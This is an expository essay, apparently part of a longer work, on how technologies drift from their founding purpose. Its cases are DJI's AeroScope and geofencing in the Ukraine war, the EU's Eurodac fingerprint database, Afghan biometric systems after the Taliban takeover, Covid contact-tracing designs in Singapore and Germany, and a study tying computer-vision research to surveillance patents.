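The case of Myanmar suggests that government measures hurt buyers more. In September 2024 the junta asked China to block exports of drone parts to the resistance, and China closed some of its land borders. An expert told ACLED that the price of a farm drone for combat had risen from about $3,000 in 2023 to about $6,250. Inflation and a falling currency account for part of the rise. The measures favored the junta, whose leader had visited Chinese drone manufacturers in November 2023 and reportedly ordered thousands of parts.

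### AeroScope

DJI introduced AeroScope in 2017 so that airports, prisons and police could find out who was flying near them. Every DJI drone broadcasts a signal with its serial number, flight path and pilot's position, and an AeroScope receiver picks it up. DJI's *Get The Facts* explains that pilots could not switch the signal off because doing so would defeat the purpose of making them accountable.

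In Akrich's terms, DJI had written a script that assumed the pilot might be reckless and the authority could be trusted. In the war, an enemy artillery battery took the authority's place. In March 2022 Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, accused Russian forces of using AeroScope to locate drone operators and strike them. A Ukrainian air-intelligence spokesman later told C4ISRNET, a defence news site, that the Russians could begin targeting his unit's operators within five or six minutes. DJI had customers for the system in both Russia and Ukraine, and Lisberg told DroneDJ that nobody had anticipated its use in war.

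Some Ukrainians also accused DJI of disabling Ukraine's own receivers. Lisberg denied any deliberate downgrade and suggested that the faulty units had lost power or internet access for long periods. That is plausible in a country under bombardment, but users had no easy way to check it. The system could favour Russia even if DJI treated both sides alike, because Ukrainian units relied heavily on DJI drones and Russia had plenty of artillery to aim at their pilots.

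DJI's control over the system was weaker than it had claimed. It sold receivers only to authorised users, but this protected pilots only if nobody else could read the signal. DJI first said the signal was encrypted, then admitted it was not, as DroneXL (2022) reported after a security researcher published the evidence. Researchers in Bochum and Saarbrücken showed that practically anyone could read a pilot's location, according to CASA's *Security vulnerabilities detected in drones made by DJI*. In May 2022, Ukrainian pilots found a way to disable the signal, but newer firmware soon blocked this method.

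The April sales halt did not affect receivers already in Russian hands, and pilots quoted in PetaPixel's *Ukrainians Say Russia is Still Tracking Their Drones with DJI AeroScope* (2022) said the tracking continued. Mezha.Media's *DJI has quietly discontinued the AeroScope drone detection system* (2023) reported that DJI had stopped making AeroScope by March 2023 without a formal announcement. DJI also switched to an encrypted signal that year because other manufacturers had begun selling receivers more widely.

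### Geofencing

Geofencing is software that blocks drones from flying in listed areas. Fortune (2015) described DJI's version, in which the drone compared its satellite position with a stored map of restricted zones. It would not take off inside a zone. If it reached the edge from outside, it slowed down and hovered, and if it got in anyway, it landed automatically. Owners with a good reason could apply to DJI for an unlocking licence. The Bochum and Saarbrücken researchers found that others could bypass the block by technical means. A drone received new zones only when someone connected it to the internet.

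DJI started its geofencing system in 2013 to keep careless pilots away from places such as airports. In 2017 it also drew a no-fly zone over most of Iraq and Syria to keep fighters there from using its drones as weapons, according to TweakTown's *Ukraine wants DJI to ground its drones used by Russia*. The zone's effect is hard to establish. When Fedorov asked DJI in 2022 to ground the drones that Russians were flying, DJI offered to fence off all of Ukraine. Because such a fence works by location, it would also have grounded the drones Ukraine was using to defend its capital.

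The offer undercuts DJI's later claim that it could not influence how people used its drones. DJI had some control over them, but less than a company has over a service it runs on its own computers. Microsoft, for example, was able to cut off part of the Israeli military's cloud service. A drone owner could escape a new geofence by staying offline or tampering with the software, while one who updated the drone in good faith would have lost the use of it.

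On 13 January 2025 DJI stopped blocking flights in restricted zones in the United States, as it had begun to do in Europe a year before. The zones became "enhanced warning zones", where the pilot sees an alert and can fly on. Robert Moses's engineer had trusted bridges because nobody could change them once they were built, but DJI could remove its block with a software update. It needed nobody's permission, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not require manufacturers to geofence their drones, as the agency told Hunterbrook Media for *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*.

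DJI (2025) argued that regulators hold the operator responsible, and that drones now have to broadcast an identifying signal called Remote ID, which makes enforcement easier. In a second post, DJI added that its maps had not always matched official ones, and that its unlocking procedure had delayed rescue services even when the FAA had already approved a flight. It denied any political motive and said its geofencing system had always been for education, not enforcement. That last claim is hard to accept, because the software could keep a drone on the ground. The rest of the case is reasonable, particularly the point that regulators had more than ten years to make geofencing compulsory and did not.

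DJI's former head of policy, Brendan Schulman, disagreed. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) quotes him as saying there was "substantial evidence" that automatic geofencing had contributed to aviation safety, especially among pilots who know little about airspace rules. Four days before the change, a small DJI drone had damaged an aircraft that was fighting wildfires in Los Angeles. The geofencing was still in force then, so the collision is better evidence of its limits than of the danger of removing it. The drone weighed less than 250 grams, and owners of such light models can turn off Remote ID. The FBI said it would have to find the pilot by "investigative means".

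## Biometric databases in Europe and Afghanistan

Officials can log each search of a government database and refuse unauthorised ones, because the data stays on the government's own servers. This gives them more control than a maker has over a drone it has sold, but two cases suggest that it doesn't make the database's founding purpose easier to protect. European legislators openly rewrote the purpose of Eurodac, the European Union's fingerprint index of asylum seekers. In Afghanistan, the government that ran a set of identity and payroll systems collapsed, and the Taliban took over its offices and whatever data was still there.

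A biometric system turns part of the body into a code, called a template, that a computer can compare with others. For a fingerprint, software records the positions of the points where ridges end or split. For an iris, it encodes the texture of the coloured ring, and for a face, it calculates a list of numbers that should be similar in every photograph of the same person. To identify someone, the system scores a fresh template against the stored ones and treats a score above a set threshold as a match. The template does not record why the person gave it. A fingerprint template stored by an asylum office can match a mark from a crime scene, and one stored by a payroll clerk can match a finger at a checkpoint. The stored data can therefore serve a new purpose whenever someone has the permission or power to run another search.

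### Eurodac's founding purpose

Under the EU's Dublin rules, one state is responsible for each asylum claim, usually the one where the person first applied or where guards first caught them crossing the border. Eurodac was meant to help officials apply these rules by showing whether an applicant had already been in another state. The title of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2725/2000* (2000) describes the regulation's purpose as comparing fingerprints "for the effective application of the Dublin Convention".

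The plan for Eurodac grew before it became law. According to EU Monitor, a site that follows EU legislation, the first draft covered asylum seekers, and governments then added people caught crossing an external border irregularly. The European Parliament's civil liberties committee criticised the governments' text in August 2000. Statewatch's *Eurodac fingerprints database* reports that the full Parliament nevertheless amended only the section on implementation.

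Eurodac opened in 2003. Its records contained fingerprints, sex, the country that took the prints, dates and reference numbers, but no names. Under the rules in force until 2026, states took prints from people aged 14 or over. Eurodac kept those of asylum applicants for ten years and those of irregular border-crossers for 18 months. Officials could also check the prints of people found living in a country illegally, but Eurodac did not store them.

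### Police access

In November 2005 the European Commission accepted that security authorities might search Eurodac in well-defined cases, but said the threshold must always be much higher than for a criminal database because the people in Eurodac had clean records. The preamble to the European Union's current Eurodac law, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1358* (2024), includes this history. An earlier revision, European Union (2013), gave police access to the database, and they began searching it in July 2015.

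The 2013 rules allowed police to search the database only in a specific case of terrorism or other serious crime, and only with a substantiated suspicion. They banned systematic searches. Police could search a person's record for three years after a state granted that person protection. After that, the system returned "no match" even if the record matched.

Police made little use of this access. National forces ran 326 searches in 2016, the first full year, according to the *Eurodac Annual Statistics Report 2024* from eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large migration databases. The number peaked at 1,592 in 2023 and fell to 858 in 2024, when Europol, the EU police agency, ran another 1,129. Together, these searches made up 0.14 percent of the year's traffic. eu-LISA later reported a combined total of 1,103 for 2025.

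The 858 national searches in 2024 produced 57 hits, but one search can match several records, so the ratio of hits to searches is not a success rate. France ran 28 searches and had 31 hits. Germany ran 761, nearly all with marks lifted from surfaces, and the published totals imply that it had at most seven hits. The conditions on access may have kept police from trawling the database. Or detectives may seldom have needed it, which would weaken the case for giving them access.

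The Leiden thesis *Mobility, control and technology in border areas* (Dekkers, 2019) argues that using Eurodac against terrorism assumes that some asylum seekers are potential terrorists and builds suspicion of immigrants into the system itself. This objection applies however often police search the database. The EU answers that the rules on police access are strict because nobody presumes these people to be criminals. Even so, the 2024 law calls for monitoring whether police access has led to indirect discrimination against asylum applicants.

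### From one purpose to ten

The Commission proposed the next revision in 2016, in response to what Peers (2024), a law professor at Royal Holloway, calls the "perceived refugee crisis". The version that became law in 2024 lists ten purposes. The first is supporting the asylum system, which now includes deciding who handles an asylum claim. The others include controlling irregular immigration, protecting children, checking visas and travel permits, producing statistics and helping the police.

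States now record a facial image as well as fingerprints, starting at age six. They also store names, birth dates, nationalities and a colour scan of any identity document. The law now also covers people rescued at sea or resettled from abroad. When people are found living illegally in a country, Eurodac now keeps their prints for five years. Authorities submitted 344,436 such sets in 2024, when the system still compared them without storing them. The retention period for irregular border-crossers also rises from 18 months to five years.

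Police can also now search the record of someone granted protection until the system erases it, rather than losing access after three years. In 2024, the old limit blocked them from almost 1.4 million records. They can now search by name or document number when they have no fingerprint. If a new EU identity store indicates that Eurodac holds a suspect's data, they can skip the check of national databases that the law otherwise requires first.

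Some of the reasons for these changes are humane. Legislators justified taking children's prints as a way to trace missing children and reunite families, and their data can help trafficking investigations. National law may also permit force to obtain the prints, but force used on children and vulnerable people must be proportionate and a last resort.

The safeguards are detailed, but several can be bypassed. A verifying authority must approve each police request, but it may belong to the same organisation as the officers who ask, and in an emergency it may check the request afterwards. An independent body must audit a sample of requests every year. The law also forbids states to pass Eurodac data to countries outside the system, except that a state deporting someone may send personal data to that person's home country to have them identified, provided it doesn't reveal the asylum claim. The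 home government may well guess that the person sought asylum, because the request comes from Europe.

The new system started on 12 June 2026 with what eu-LISA (2026) called its first phase. It is connected to a matching service shared with other EU databases. Some countries, including the Netherlands, reported technical trouble at the start, according to Internazionale's *EU asylum database malfunctions on migration pact launch day* (2026).

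### Who purpose limitation binds

The law still includes purpose limitation, so officials may process data in Eurodac only for the purposes listed there and in a few related laws. The rule binds everyone who uses the database, but legislators can add purposes if they respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which allows an intrusion on privacy only if it has a basis in law and is necessary and proportionate. The rule also leaves states free to process the data they collect for Eurodac in their own databases, under national law.

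Many scholars call police access to Eurodac function creep, but it does not fit Koops's definition well, since that requires a change people fail to notice. Legislators admitted in the preamble that police access was "a further development to the original purpose". Dekkers's thesis counts Eurodac as an example, but one of its conditions for function creep is a lack of clear policy on how to use the technology, and Eurodac has had detailed rules from the start. It is more accurate to say that lawmakers openly changed their minds, as Singapore's did over its Covid contact-tracing data.

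Legislating police access to the asylum fingerprint database in public had some value. Anyone could read the drafts, and outsiders could use the published search figures to argue about whether police need the access. But the people in the database could not vote for the lawmakers, and they could not apply for asylum without giving their fingerprints.

### What foreign donors built in Afghanistan

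One early use of biometrics on Afghans was in distributing aid. In 2002, while more than 1.5 million refugees were returning from Pakistan, the UN refugee agency introduced iris scans to catch people who claimed money more than once, according to Toronto Metropolitan University (2021). Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans*, published in March 2022, examines six larger systems that followed, which private companies built for foreign governments and institutions or with their help.

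| System | Purpose | What it held besides biometrics | Evidence of Taliban access |
|---|---|---|---|
| National identity cards (e-Tazkira) | Identifying citizens | Relatives, religion, ethnicity, profession | Ministry offices could open it, but no source confirms a search |
| US military database (ABIS) | Identifying security risks and people working for US forces | For local staff, which US agency employed them | Captured scanners held some records |
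| Afghan police and army database (AABIS) | Keeping criminals and Taliban members out of the forces | Cross-checks against prison and police records | Unknown |
| Army and police payroll (APPS) | Paying soldiers and police | Home address, family, two character witnesses | Sources contradict each other |
| Supreme Court payroll | Paying judges | Address, family, car and number plate | Judges believe so, but nobody has confirmed it |
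| Intelligence service payroll | Paying intelligence staff | Similar personal details | A former official said so, but nobody has confirmed it |

Some of Afghanistan's biometric databases grew well beyond their first purpose. The US military's programme began as a way to track suspected terrorists, and the military reportedly wanted to enrol 80 percent of the population, according to EFF, an American digital rights group. The military's guide for commanders told them to enrol everyone living in their area. The police payroll that the United Nations Development Programme set up in 2007 held names, ranks and bank details but no biometrics. In early 2021 its American-funded successor, APPS, which listed every policeman's home and relatives, added fingerprints and iris scans from the vetting database meant to keep the Taliban out of the police.

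Many Afghans saw the danger and hid their occupations when they registered for identity cards. A former deputy commander registered as a farmer, and five of the six judges whom Human Rights Watch interviewed left out their profession. Hiding an occupation works only until someone compares databases, because a judge listed as a shopkeeper on an identity card has the same fingerprints in the court payroll.

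### What the Taliban obtained

Five days after Kabul fell, the National Security Archive (2021) noted The Intercept's report, based on US military sources, that the Taliban had seized the army's handheld scanners, known as HIIDE. Accounts differ on how much data a captured scanner exposes. According to Techdirt (2021), experts told MIT Technology Review that it provides only limited access because the data is stored on remote servers. Two US service members told Human Rights Watch that both generations of the device could store at least several thousand profiles locally, including which US agency a person worked for. Both accounts may be right, since a few thousand records are a small share of a database of at least 2.5 million but still a serious danger to the people in one district.

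Eileen Guo and Hikmat Noori, who wrote the MIT Technology Review investigation, considered the Afghan government's own databases the greater threat, according to il manifesto's *An American panopticon is now in the hands of the Taliban*. Techdirt thought the Taliban almost certainly had these databases already, but that is uncertain for APPS, the most worrying of them. One former official said the Taliban had access to it. But in March 2022 a former government adviser told Human Rights Watch that ministry staff had lost access a week before Kabul fell. Technology officers had told the adviser they believed the Americans had taken the servers out of the country. Neither the US government nor Netlinks, the contractor, gave a substantive answer.

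Thompson's *A cautionary tale on mass data collection, from Afghanistan* cites sources with direct knowledge of the digitisation projects who say that the Taliban gained access to databases. This does not show that the Taliban used them, and the access may not last without technicians. The Taliban reportedly detained two senior staff of one company to make it keep its system running, but the company refused.

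### Evidence of use against people

The best evidence of a biometric search comes from a former military commander whom the Taliban held for 12 days in November 2021. They took his fingerprints and scanned his irises with a HIIDE device, which he recognised from his own training. He said they told him that they would kill him if it confirmed that he had been in the military. The device found no match, although it might have been expected to hold his data, and they let him go.

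Other cases are less certain. Taliban members looking for a judge known for her work against domestic violence went to her mother's house. She said that only the Supreme Court system had the address, but a neighbour or colleague could also have known it. Judges on a Telegram group reported that fingerprints had identified a colleague who was renewing his passport in Bamiyan. Their report is second-hand, though a passport office is a likely place for such a match. A Taliban commander told an American news site that his unit was using national databases to find information on journalists and human rights workers. He may well have known whether this was true, but he also had an interest in frightening people.

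Human Rights Watch documented the killing or disappearance of 47 former members of the security forces between mid-August and the end of October 2021, but did not establish that biometric data led the killers to any of them. The Taliban had other means, including the printed lists of names and photographs that the commander saw at checkpoints. Human Rights Watch concluded only that the Taliban "may have already used the data in some cases". Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* reached no firmer conclusion. The lack of proof is weak reassurance, because most of the people who could confirm a successful match are the Taliban and their victims.

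### A new owner

In Europe, the old rules applied until legislators replaced them, and the new ones still bind officials, who must log searches and face audits. The Taliban did not need to change any rules because Afghanistan had no data protection law, and Human Rights Watch doubts that one would have been enough. The identity-card system let each regional office open only its own region's records, but this limit depended on which office a user sat in, and the Taliban now controlled the offices. A UN staff member said that the data belonged to the Afghan government, and that the Taliban were now the government.

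Eurodac's rules would have done little better in Afghanistan, because they depend on officials who obey courts. Its structure offers some protection, since an EU agency runs the central system. A government that takes power in one country cannot seize that system, though it would inherit the country's own databases. After a database changes hands, people are protected mostly if their data was never collected, or was deleted or removed in time. If the account of the APPS servers is true, removing them did more to protect Afghan soldiers than any rule on access. Nobody seems to have planned for the loss of the scanners. Biometric Update's *The latest lesson on biometric data privacy could cost people's lives* reports that government documents show no instructions to operators on reducing the risk of losing data.

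RAND has since recommended that security agencies justify their need for biometric systems before buying them, according to Kimery (2026), *RAND warns security biometrics, digital ID can become tools for targeting*. The vetting database would probably have passed this test, since keeping infiltrators out of the police was an urgent need. Donors also needed to ask who would hold the records if the government fell. They had reason to, because local journalists reported in 2016 and 2017 that the Taliban were stopping buses and using biometric scanners to find and execute members of the security forces, according to Privacy International's *Afghanistan*. It is unclear where the scanners' data came from. The payroll system took in soldiers' and policemen's biometrics in early 2021, a year after the United States signed an agreement to withdraw.

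## Covid contact tracing: Singapore's system and the Apple–Google design

One safeguard tested in Covid contact tracing was never to collect the data, which is more drastic than removing a database in time. In 2020 health officials wanted to reach everyone who had been close to an infected person, and phones' short-range Bluetooth radios offered a way to detect such contact. Singapore's government launched its TraceTogether app on 20 March. In April, Apple and Google, whose operating systems run nearly all smartphones, published a joint design. Both systems had the founding purpose of slowing the epidemic, and both had phones exchange codes. Singapore's government could turn its codes into names, which nobody could do under the Apple–Google design.

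### From a code to a name in Singapore

TraceTogether users registered their contact details and identity with the government, whose server made the codes that each phone broadcast. According to Deloitte, a consulting firm that examined the published source code, each code lasted 15 minutes and contained the user's ID and a validity period, both encrypted. A phone fetched 100 codes at a time, enough for a day. The encryption key stayed on the server.

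Each phone broadcast its current code and stored the codes it received from phones nearby. The phone's owner could not read the stored codes, and the app deleted them after 25 days. If a user tested positive, officials gave them a number that released the stored codes to the government's server, according to CAIDG's *Strengthening measures for safe reopening of activities* (2020), a commentary from a research centre at Singapore Management University. Officials could then decrypt the codes, look up the people behind them and pass the names to contact tracers.

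The system therefore depended on its register of users. When someone left the programme, the government deleted their identity number and contact number from the server, and the codes their device had already given to others could no longer be decrypted. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, explained this in a written answer to Parliament, *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration (PQ Reply by Minister Vivian Balakrishnan)* (2021). Records that an infected user had already uploaded stayed on the server.

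### Codes without a register

The Apple–Google system, called Exposure Notification, was software that health authorities could build their own apps on. It had no register of users, and each phone made its own codes. Google's *Exposure Notification Cryptography Specification* (2020) gives the method. Once a day the phone generates a random 16-byte number, the daily key. It also divides time into numbered ten-minute intervals. To make a code, it derives a second key from the daily key and uses that to encrypt the number of the current interval:

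code = AES(HKDF(daily key), interval number)

HKDF is a standard function for deriving one key from another, and AES is a standard cipher. Anyone who has a phone's daily key can recompute all 144 possible codes for that day, one for each ten-minute interval, but someone who has only the codes cannot tell which came from the same phone. According to Google's *Exposure Notification Bluetooth Specification*, the phone switches to a new code about every 15 minutes so that nobody can track it by its signal.

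The phone stores its own daily keys for 14 days, along with the codes it has received. If the user tests positive and agrees to share the result, the phone uploads its recent daily keys to a server, which sends them to every participating phone. Each phone recomputes the infected person's codes and checks them against those it has received, allowing a two-hour difference in timing. If it finds a match, it warns its owner. The server has no record of who received a warning, and the keys of people who never test positive stay on their phones.

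The design sends an infected person's daily keys to everyone, so someone who had placed Bluetooth receivers around a city could trace that person's movements past them for a day at a time. A user who had met only one person that week would also know from an alert who was infected. Whoever runs the server must not keep identifying details about the phones that upload keys, but the cryptography does not enforce this rule.

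### What police could find out

Singapore and Germany also used check-in services, which recorded the places people visited instead of their contacts. SafeEntry was Singapore's national system for logging visits to shops, offices and other premises. Luca was a private German app for restaurants, bars and events. The four systems could give an investigator very different information.

| System | What it recorded | Who could name the people | What police could learn |
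|---|---|---|---|
| TraceTogether | Codes from nearby phones, kept on the user's device unless the user tested positive | The government | Who had been near this person in the past 25 days |
| Apple–Google | Random codes from nearby phones, kept on the user's phone | Nobody | At most, whether two phones in police hands had been near each other |
| SafeEntry | Identity, place and time, on a government server | The government | Who had entered this building, and when |
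| Luca | Name, contact details, place and time, encrypted on a server | A health office, with the venue's agreement | Who had been in this restaurant that evening |

The mathematics of the Apple–Google system would let police check only whether two particular phones had been near each other. If they could extract the daily keys from one phone, they could recompute its codes and search for them on the second. They would learn nothing about the strangers whose codes were also stored on that second phone.

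TraceTogether's design somewhat limited the police. It recorded no locations, and most of the data stayed on people's own devices, so an investigator had to obtain a phone or token rather than search a national database of contacts. Centralised systems can also vary considerably. In *Hansel and Gretel and the Virus*, Hoepman (2021) proposed two centralised protocols that do not let anyone reconstruct a device's past locations, although he warned that all digital contact tracing has the character of mass surveillance.

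### The promise and the murder case

In June 2020 the government announced that it would also hand out TraceTogether tokens, small devices for people without a suitable phone. Many Singaporeans worried about surveillance. Balakrishnan told reporters that the data was "only used for contact tracing", according to the South China Morning Post's *Singapore to give out coronavirus tracing devices called TraceTogether Tokens*. By January 2021, 78 percent of residents had joined TraceTogether.

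On 4 January 2021 Christopher de Souza, a member of parliament, asked about police use of the data, and the government answered that the police could obtain it. Gerald Giam, an opposition member, recalled in a speech the next month that he had thought this answer unlikely because it would cause an outcry (Giam 2021, *TraceTogether and police investigations*).

Balakrishnan explained the legal position on 5 January. Section 20 of Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) lets police order anyone to produce data for a criminal investigation, and nothing exempted TraceTogether. "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier," he said (Balakrishnan, 2021, *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*). He compared the data to phone and bank records, which police could also demand.

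The restraint had therefore never existed in law, because a minister's description of what the system was for could not suspend a statute already in force. Sylvia Lim, another opposition member, argued in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (Lim, 2021) that the government could have avoided the row by being clear from the start. That seems right, although fewer people might then have joined. Mothership (2021) reported that Balakrishnan took full responsibility for the anxiety the disclosure had caused.

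The police had used the power once. Desmond Tan, a minister of state for home affairs, told Parliament that they had requested data about a murder committed in May 2020 (Tan, 2021, *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*). They got nothing useful because the suspect's phone did not have the app. When a member asked when police first accessed the data, Tan gave only the month of the murder, so it is unclear whether the request came before or after Balakrishnan's assurance in June.

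The police evidently received some data in this case. When the government deleted its contact-tracing data in 2024, it made an exception for data from the case, which police will keep indefinitely for any challenge to the conviction or sentence, according to *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), a notice from the digital ministry (MDDI). The data may have come from other people's devices.

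### Seven kinds of serious offence

In February 2021 Parliament passed an urgent law to settle what the police could do. MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) sets out the terms. Public agencies could use identifiable data from TraceTogether and SafeEntry only for contact tracing, except in investigations and trials for seven categories of offence:

- offences with firearms, explosives, corrosive substances or dangerous weapons
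- terrorism
- causing or concealing a death, or deliberately causing life-threatening injury
- drug offences that carry the death penalty
- escape from custody by someone likely to cause imminent harm
- kidnapping and hostage-taking
- rape and other serious sexual assault

These limits overrode every other written law, including section 20. An official who misused the data faced a fine of up to 20,000 Singapore dollars, two years in prison, or both. Tan added that only officers of inspector rank or above could make a request, that the Criminal Investigation Department had to approve it, and that the police would log who had opened the data.

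Several members wanted the police to have more access, for example in cases of molestation or crimes against vulnerable people. Tan agreed that the data would help, but said those offences ranked below the seven in seriousness. He also conceded that if a court tried a serious and a lesser offence together, it would not be feasible to keep the data out of the lesser one.

Tan defended keeping some police access with examples such as a hypothetical terrorist attack, in which police would need to find the other plotters quickly. Proximity data could well help in such a case, but the only real request for the data had produced nothing useful, and a plotter who expected a search could leave the phone or token at home.

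The law gave police less access to the data than they had before, but more than the government had promised. It also added protections, because an official who broke it could go to prison and only Parliament could change it. Before January 2021, the case came close to what Koops calls function creep, because people could not see that the system had a second use. After February, that use was public and limited.

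Participation kept growing, to about 92 percent of residents over six by the end of April. By then, only 1,155 people had asked to leave. This is weak evidence that people approved, because the government was still distributing tokens and, since September 2020, had been testing venues that admitted only people who checked in with TraceTogether. CAIDG had warned that these check-ins would in effect push people into a voluntary programme. They would also let the state combine two kinds of data to see whom a person had met and where.

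The law required the government to delete the data once it no longer needed the systems, which it did slowly. The health ministry stopped uploads from devices on 26 April 2022, according to its *TraceTogether Data* (2023). The government deleted the remaining data, except for data from the murder case, by 1 February 2024.

### Two apps in Germany

Germany's federal app, the Corona-Warn-App, used the Apple–Google system. Luca, a separate app, recorded visits to places such as restaurants. DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022) describes how guests entered their personal details, scanned a code on arrival and logged out when they left, which spared restaurants the paper forms the state had required. The venue held the encrypted records but could not read them. According to Science Media Center's *Luca-App*, if a guest turned out to be infected, the venue released the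 records to the local health office, which could decrypt them, and Luca deleted them after 30 days. Hoch (2021), the health minister of Rhineland-Palatinate in western Germany, reported that the state paid about €1.7 million to use Luca and connect all 24 of its health offices.

German law was stricter than Singapore's. Since November 2020, section 28a of the Infection Protection Act had allowed contact data to be used only for tracing infections, with no exception for serious crime. Luca's developer, culture4life, said it often received requests from law enforcement and routinely refused them.

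On the night of 29 November 2021, a man suffered severe head injuries outside a pub in Mainz and later died. Police looking for witnesses asked the health office for the Luca guest list, with the agreement of prosecutors, and the office sent them a password-protected spreadsheet. Nobody had to break any encryption, because the health office was entitled to read the data. Luca's design required the health office and the venue to cooperate, but it could not check why the office wanted a list.

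Early reports said that police had obtained the details of 21 people from Luca, and the state's data protection commissioner gave the same figure in January 2022. The commissioner's later *Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz 2022* (LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz, 2023) corrects it. The spreadsheet listed 48 people, and the 21 came from paper forms that police had collected at the pub the same day. Some reports, including Murphy's *Germany’s Covid tracing app data used illegally by police* (2022), also said that the health office had simulated an infection to get the data, but the commissioner's report does not mention this.

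The commissioner ruled that police had broken the law with both the spreadsheet and the paper forms, and lodged a formal objection with the state justice ministry. The authorities had already admitted fault, and prosecutors apologised. But the chief prosecutor's office in Koblenz reviewed the file and decided the access had been lawful. The justice minister reported this to a parliamentary committee in March 2022 and offered to explain the reasoning only in a closed session (Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz, 2022).

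The same review covered cases in which investigators had used paper contact lists. The chief prosecutor's office approved their use in two cases of attempted manslaughter and one of suspected gang theft because it considered the crimes serious. It rejected their use in a case about a sexual insult to a waitress. Prosecutors were thus weighing the seriousness of the crime, much as Singapore's Parliament had, although the commissioner read the German statute as giving them no such discretion. Mainz was the only case in the review that involved Luca. According to BDK, a detectives' union, police in the neighbouring state of Baden-Württemberg also tried to get contact data, apparently without success.

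Police in Mainz could not have used the Corona-Warn-App to find out who was in the pub. The Apple–Google system did not track locations, as 9to5Mac pointed out, and it did not record names. The police had a cooperative health office and prosecutors willing to read the law generously, but neither would have helped with this app, because courts, ministers and officials cannot repurpose data that nobody has collected.

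However, the principle protects people only from misuse of data that a particular system doesn't collect. German police could still collect paper forms, and Singapore's police could still demand phone and bank records.

### The price

The Apple–Google design also kept data from health officials. It could warn people, but it could not give contact tracers names to call, and people who received a warning had to decide what to do about it. Bluetooth signals pass through some walls, so a phone may report a contact when no infection could have occurred. TraceTogether's developers wanted human tracers to question people and rule out such cases. Singapore's digital ministry said that its digital tools, including TraceTogether and SafeEntry, had together cut the average tracing time from four days to less than a day and a half. That figure does not separate TraceTogether's effect from SafeEntry's,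 and it comes from the government that was promoting them.

Contact data helps only if health offices have time to act on it, so anonymous warnings were more useful when there were too many infections for staff to telephone every contact. At one stage of the epidemic, Berlin's districts stopped tracing every case and recommended the Corona-Warn-App to everyone, according to a government reply published by the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, the city's parliament. The reply adds that health offices could still trace outbreaks in places such as care homes without using Luca.

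Some governments still wanted the data. Balakrishnan objected that in a decentralised system "no one really has an overall view of the data", as quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Singapore aims to keep coronavirus contact tracing app voluntary, considers other devices*. Singapore considered the Apple–Google system but decided against it in June 2020 as unsuited to local conditions, according to MFA's *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Skype Interview* (2020). The *NHS App Security Paper* describes Britain's plan for an app whose users would report symptoms and send their contact records to a central system, which would calculate the risk of each encounter. Britain gave up that plan in June 2020 and adopted the Apple–Google system.

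Governments could not add a central database to the companies' software. Apple restricted what ordinary apps could do with Bluetooth while running in the background, and the Apple–Google system was the way around this restriction. The operating system generated the codes, so an app could not insert anything that identified the user. A health ministry had to accept this design or build an app that worked less well on iPhones. The design protected privacy, but it meant that two companies that did not answer to voters had settled a question of public health policy that elected governments wanted to decide for themselves.

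Part of Apple and Google's own commitment was only a promise. Google's *COVID-19 Exposure Notification Using Bluetooth Low Energy* states that only public health authorities will use the system, and only for managing the Covid pandemic. Apple and Google could change those limits with a software update, much as DJI switched off its geofencing. But an update could collect names only from then on, whereas a change in the law, like the one that opened Eurodac to the police, can expose records that people gave years earlier under different rules.

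## Computer-vision research and surveillance

Apple and Google knew what their contact-tracing software would be used for, but researchers in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images and video, usually know much less about how their work will be used. The same published method may find a tumour in a scan, a cyclist in front of a car or a wanted person's face in a crowd. Some researchers have tried to limit later uses, mostly by releasing collections of photographs for research only, and one well-known researcher stopped working in the field.

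### From papers to patents

In *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (*Nature*, June 2025), Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues investigated how the field's research is used. They studied more than 19,000 papers from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, the field's leading conference, from 1990 to 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them, according to the press release on Nature Asia (2025).

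The team read a random sample of 100 papers and 100 patents and found that 90 percent of the papers and 86 percent of the patents extracted data about people. Across the whole collection, the number of papers that contributed to surveillance patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. Researchers in the United States and China wrote by far the most of these papers. According to Trinity College Dublin, where Birhane works, Microsoft was the top institution, followed by Carnegie Mellon and MIT.

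*The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the study, describes how the documents were sorted. For each document in the sample, readers recorded the most specific kind of human data it dealt with, which could be a body part such as a face, a whole body (as when software counts shoppers), a place where people live or work, or some other trace of a person. In the full collection, any patent that contained at least one of 57 listed words and phrases counted as a surveillance patent.

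Some widely repeated figures come from the preprint, not the published summary: 68 percent of the 200 documents dealt with human bodies or body parts, only 1 percent dealt solely with non-human data, and more than 11,000 patents counted as surveillance patents. The preprint also reports that the share of patented papers linked to surveillance rose from 50 percent in the 1990s to 79 percent in the 2010s.

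The study's other main finding is that vision researchers often use "object" for anything a program can pick out, including people. One patent refers to "objects such as people and vehicles". One paper on classifying objects never mentions people in its text, but tiny lettering in its first figure lists "person" and "person sitting" among the classes. Kalluri said in 404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings* that there had been a concerted effort in patent law to make "object" cover humans.

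The preprint calls this obfuscation, but there is a more innocent explanation. Detection programs treat people as one category among many and use the same mathematics to find people and chairs. Patent applicants also gain from broad terms, which cover more products. The preprint gives examples of the habit but does not measure how common it is. Even if nobody meant to hide anything, someone searching the literature for work on watching people would miss much of it.

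### What the counts include

The word list is the weakest part of the method because it includes words such as "face", "hand", "office", "street", "man" and "purchase", which can appear in patents unrelated to surveillance. The team checked each word against ten random patents and dropped unreliable ones such as "store", but ten patents is a small sample. The method also misses some surveillance patents, because the data linking papers to patents missed about a fifth of the citations and the team could search only the abstracts of some patents.

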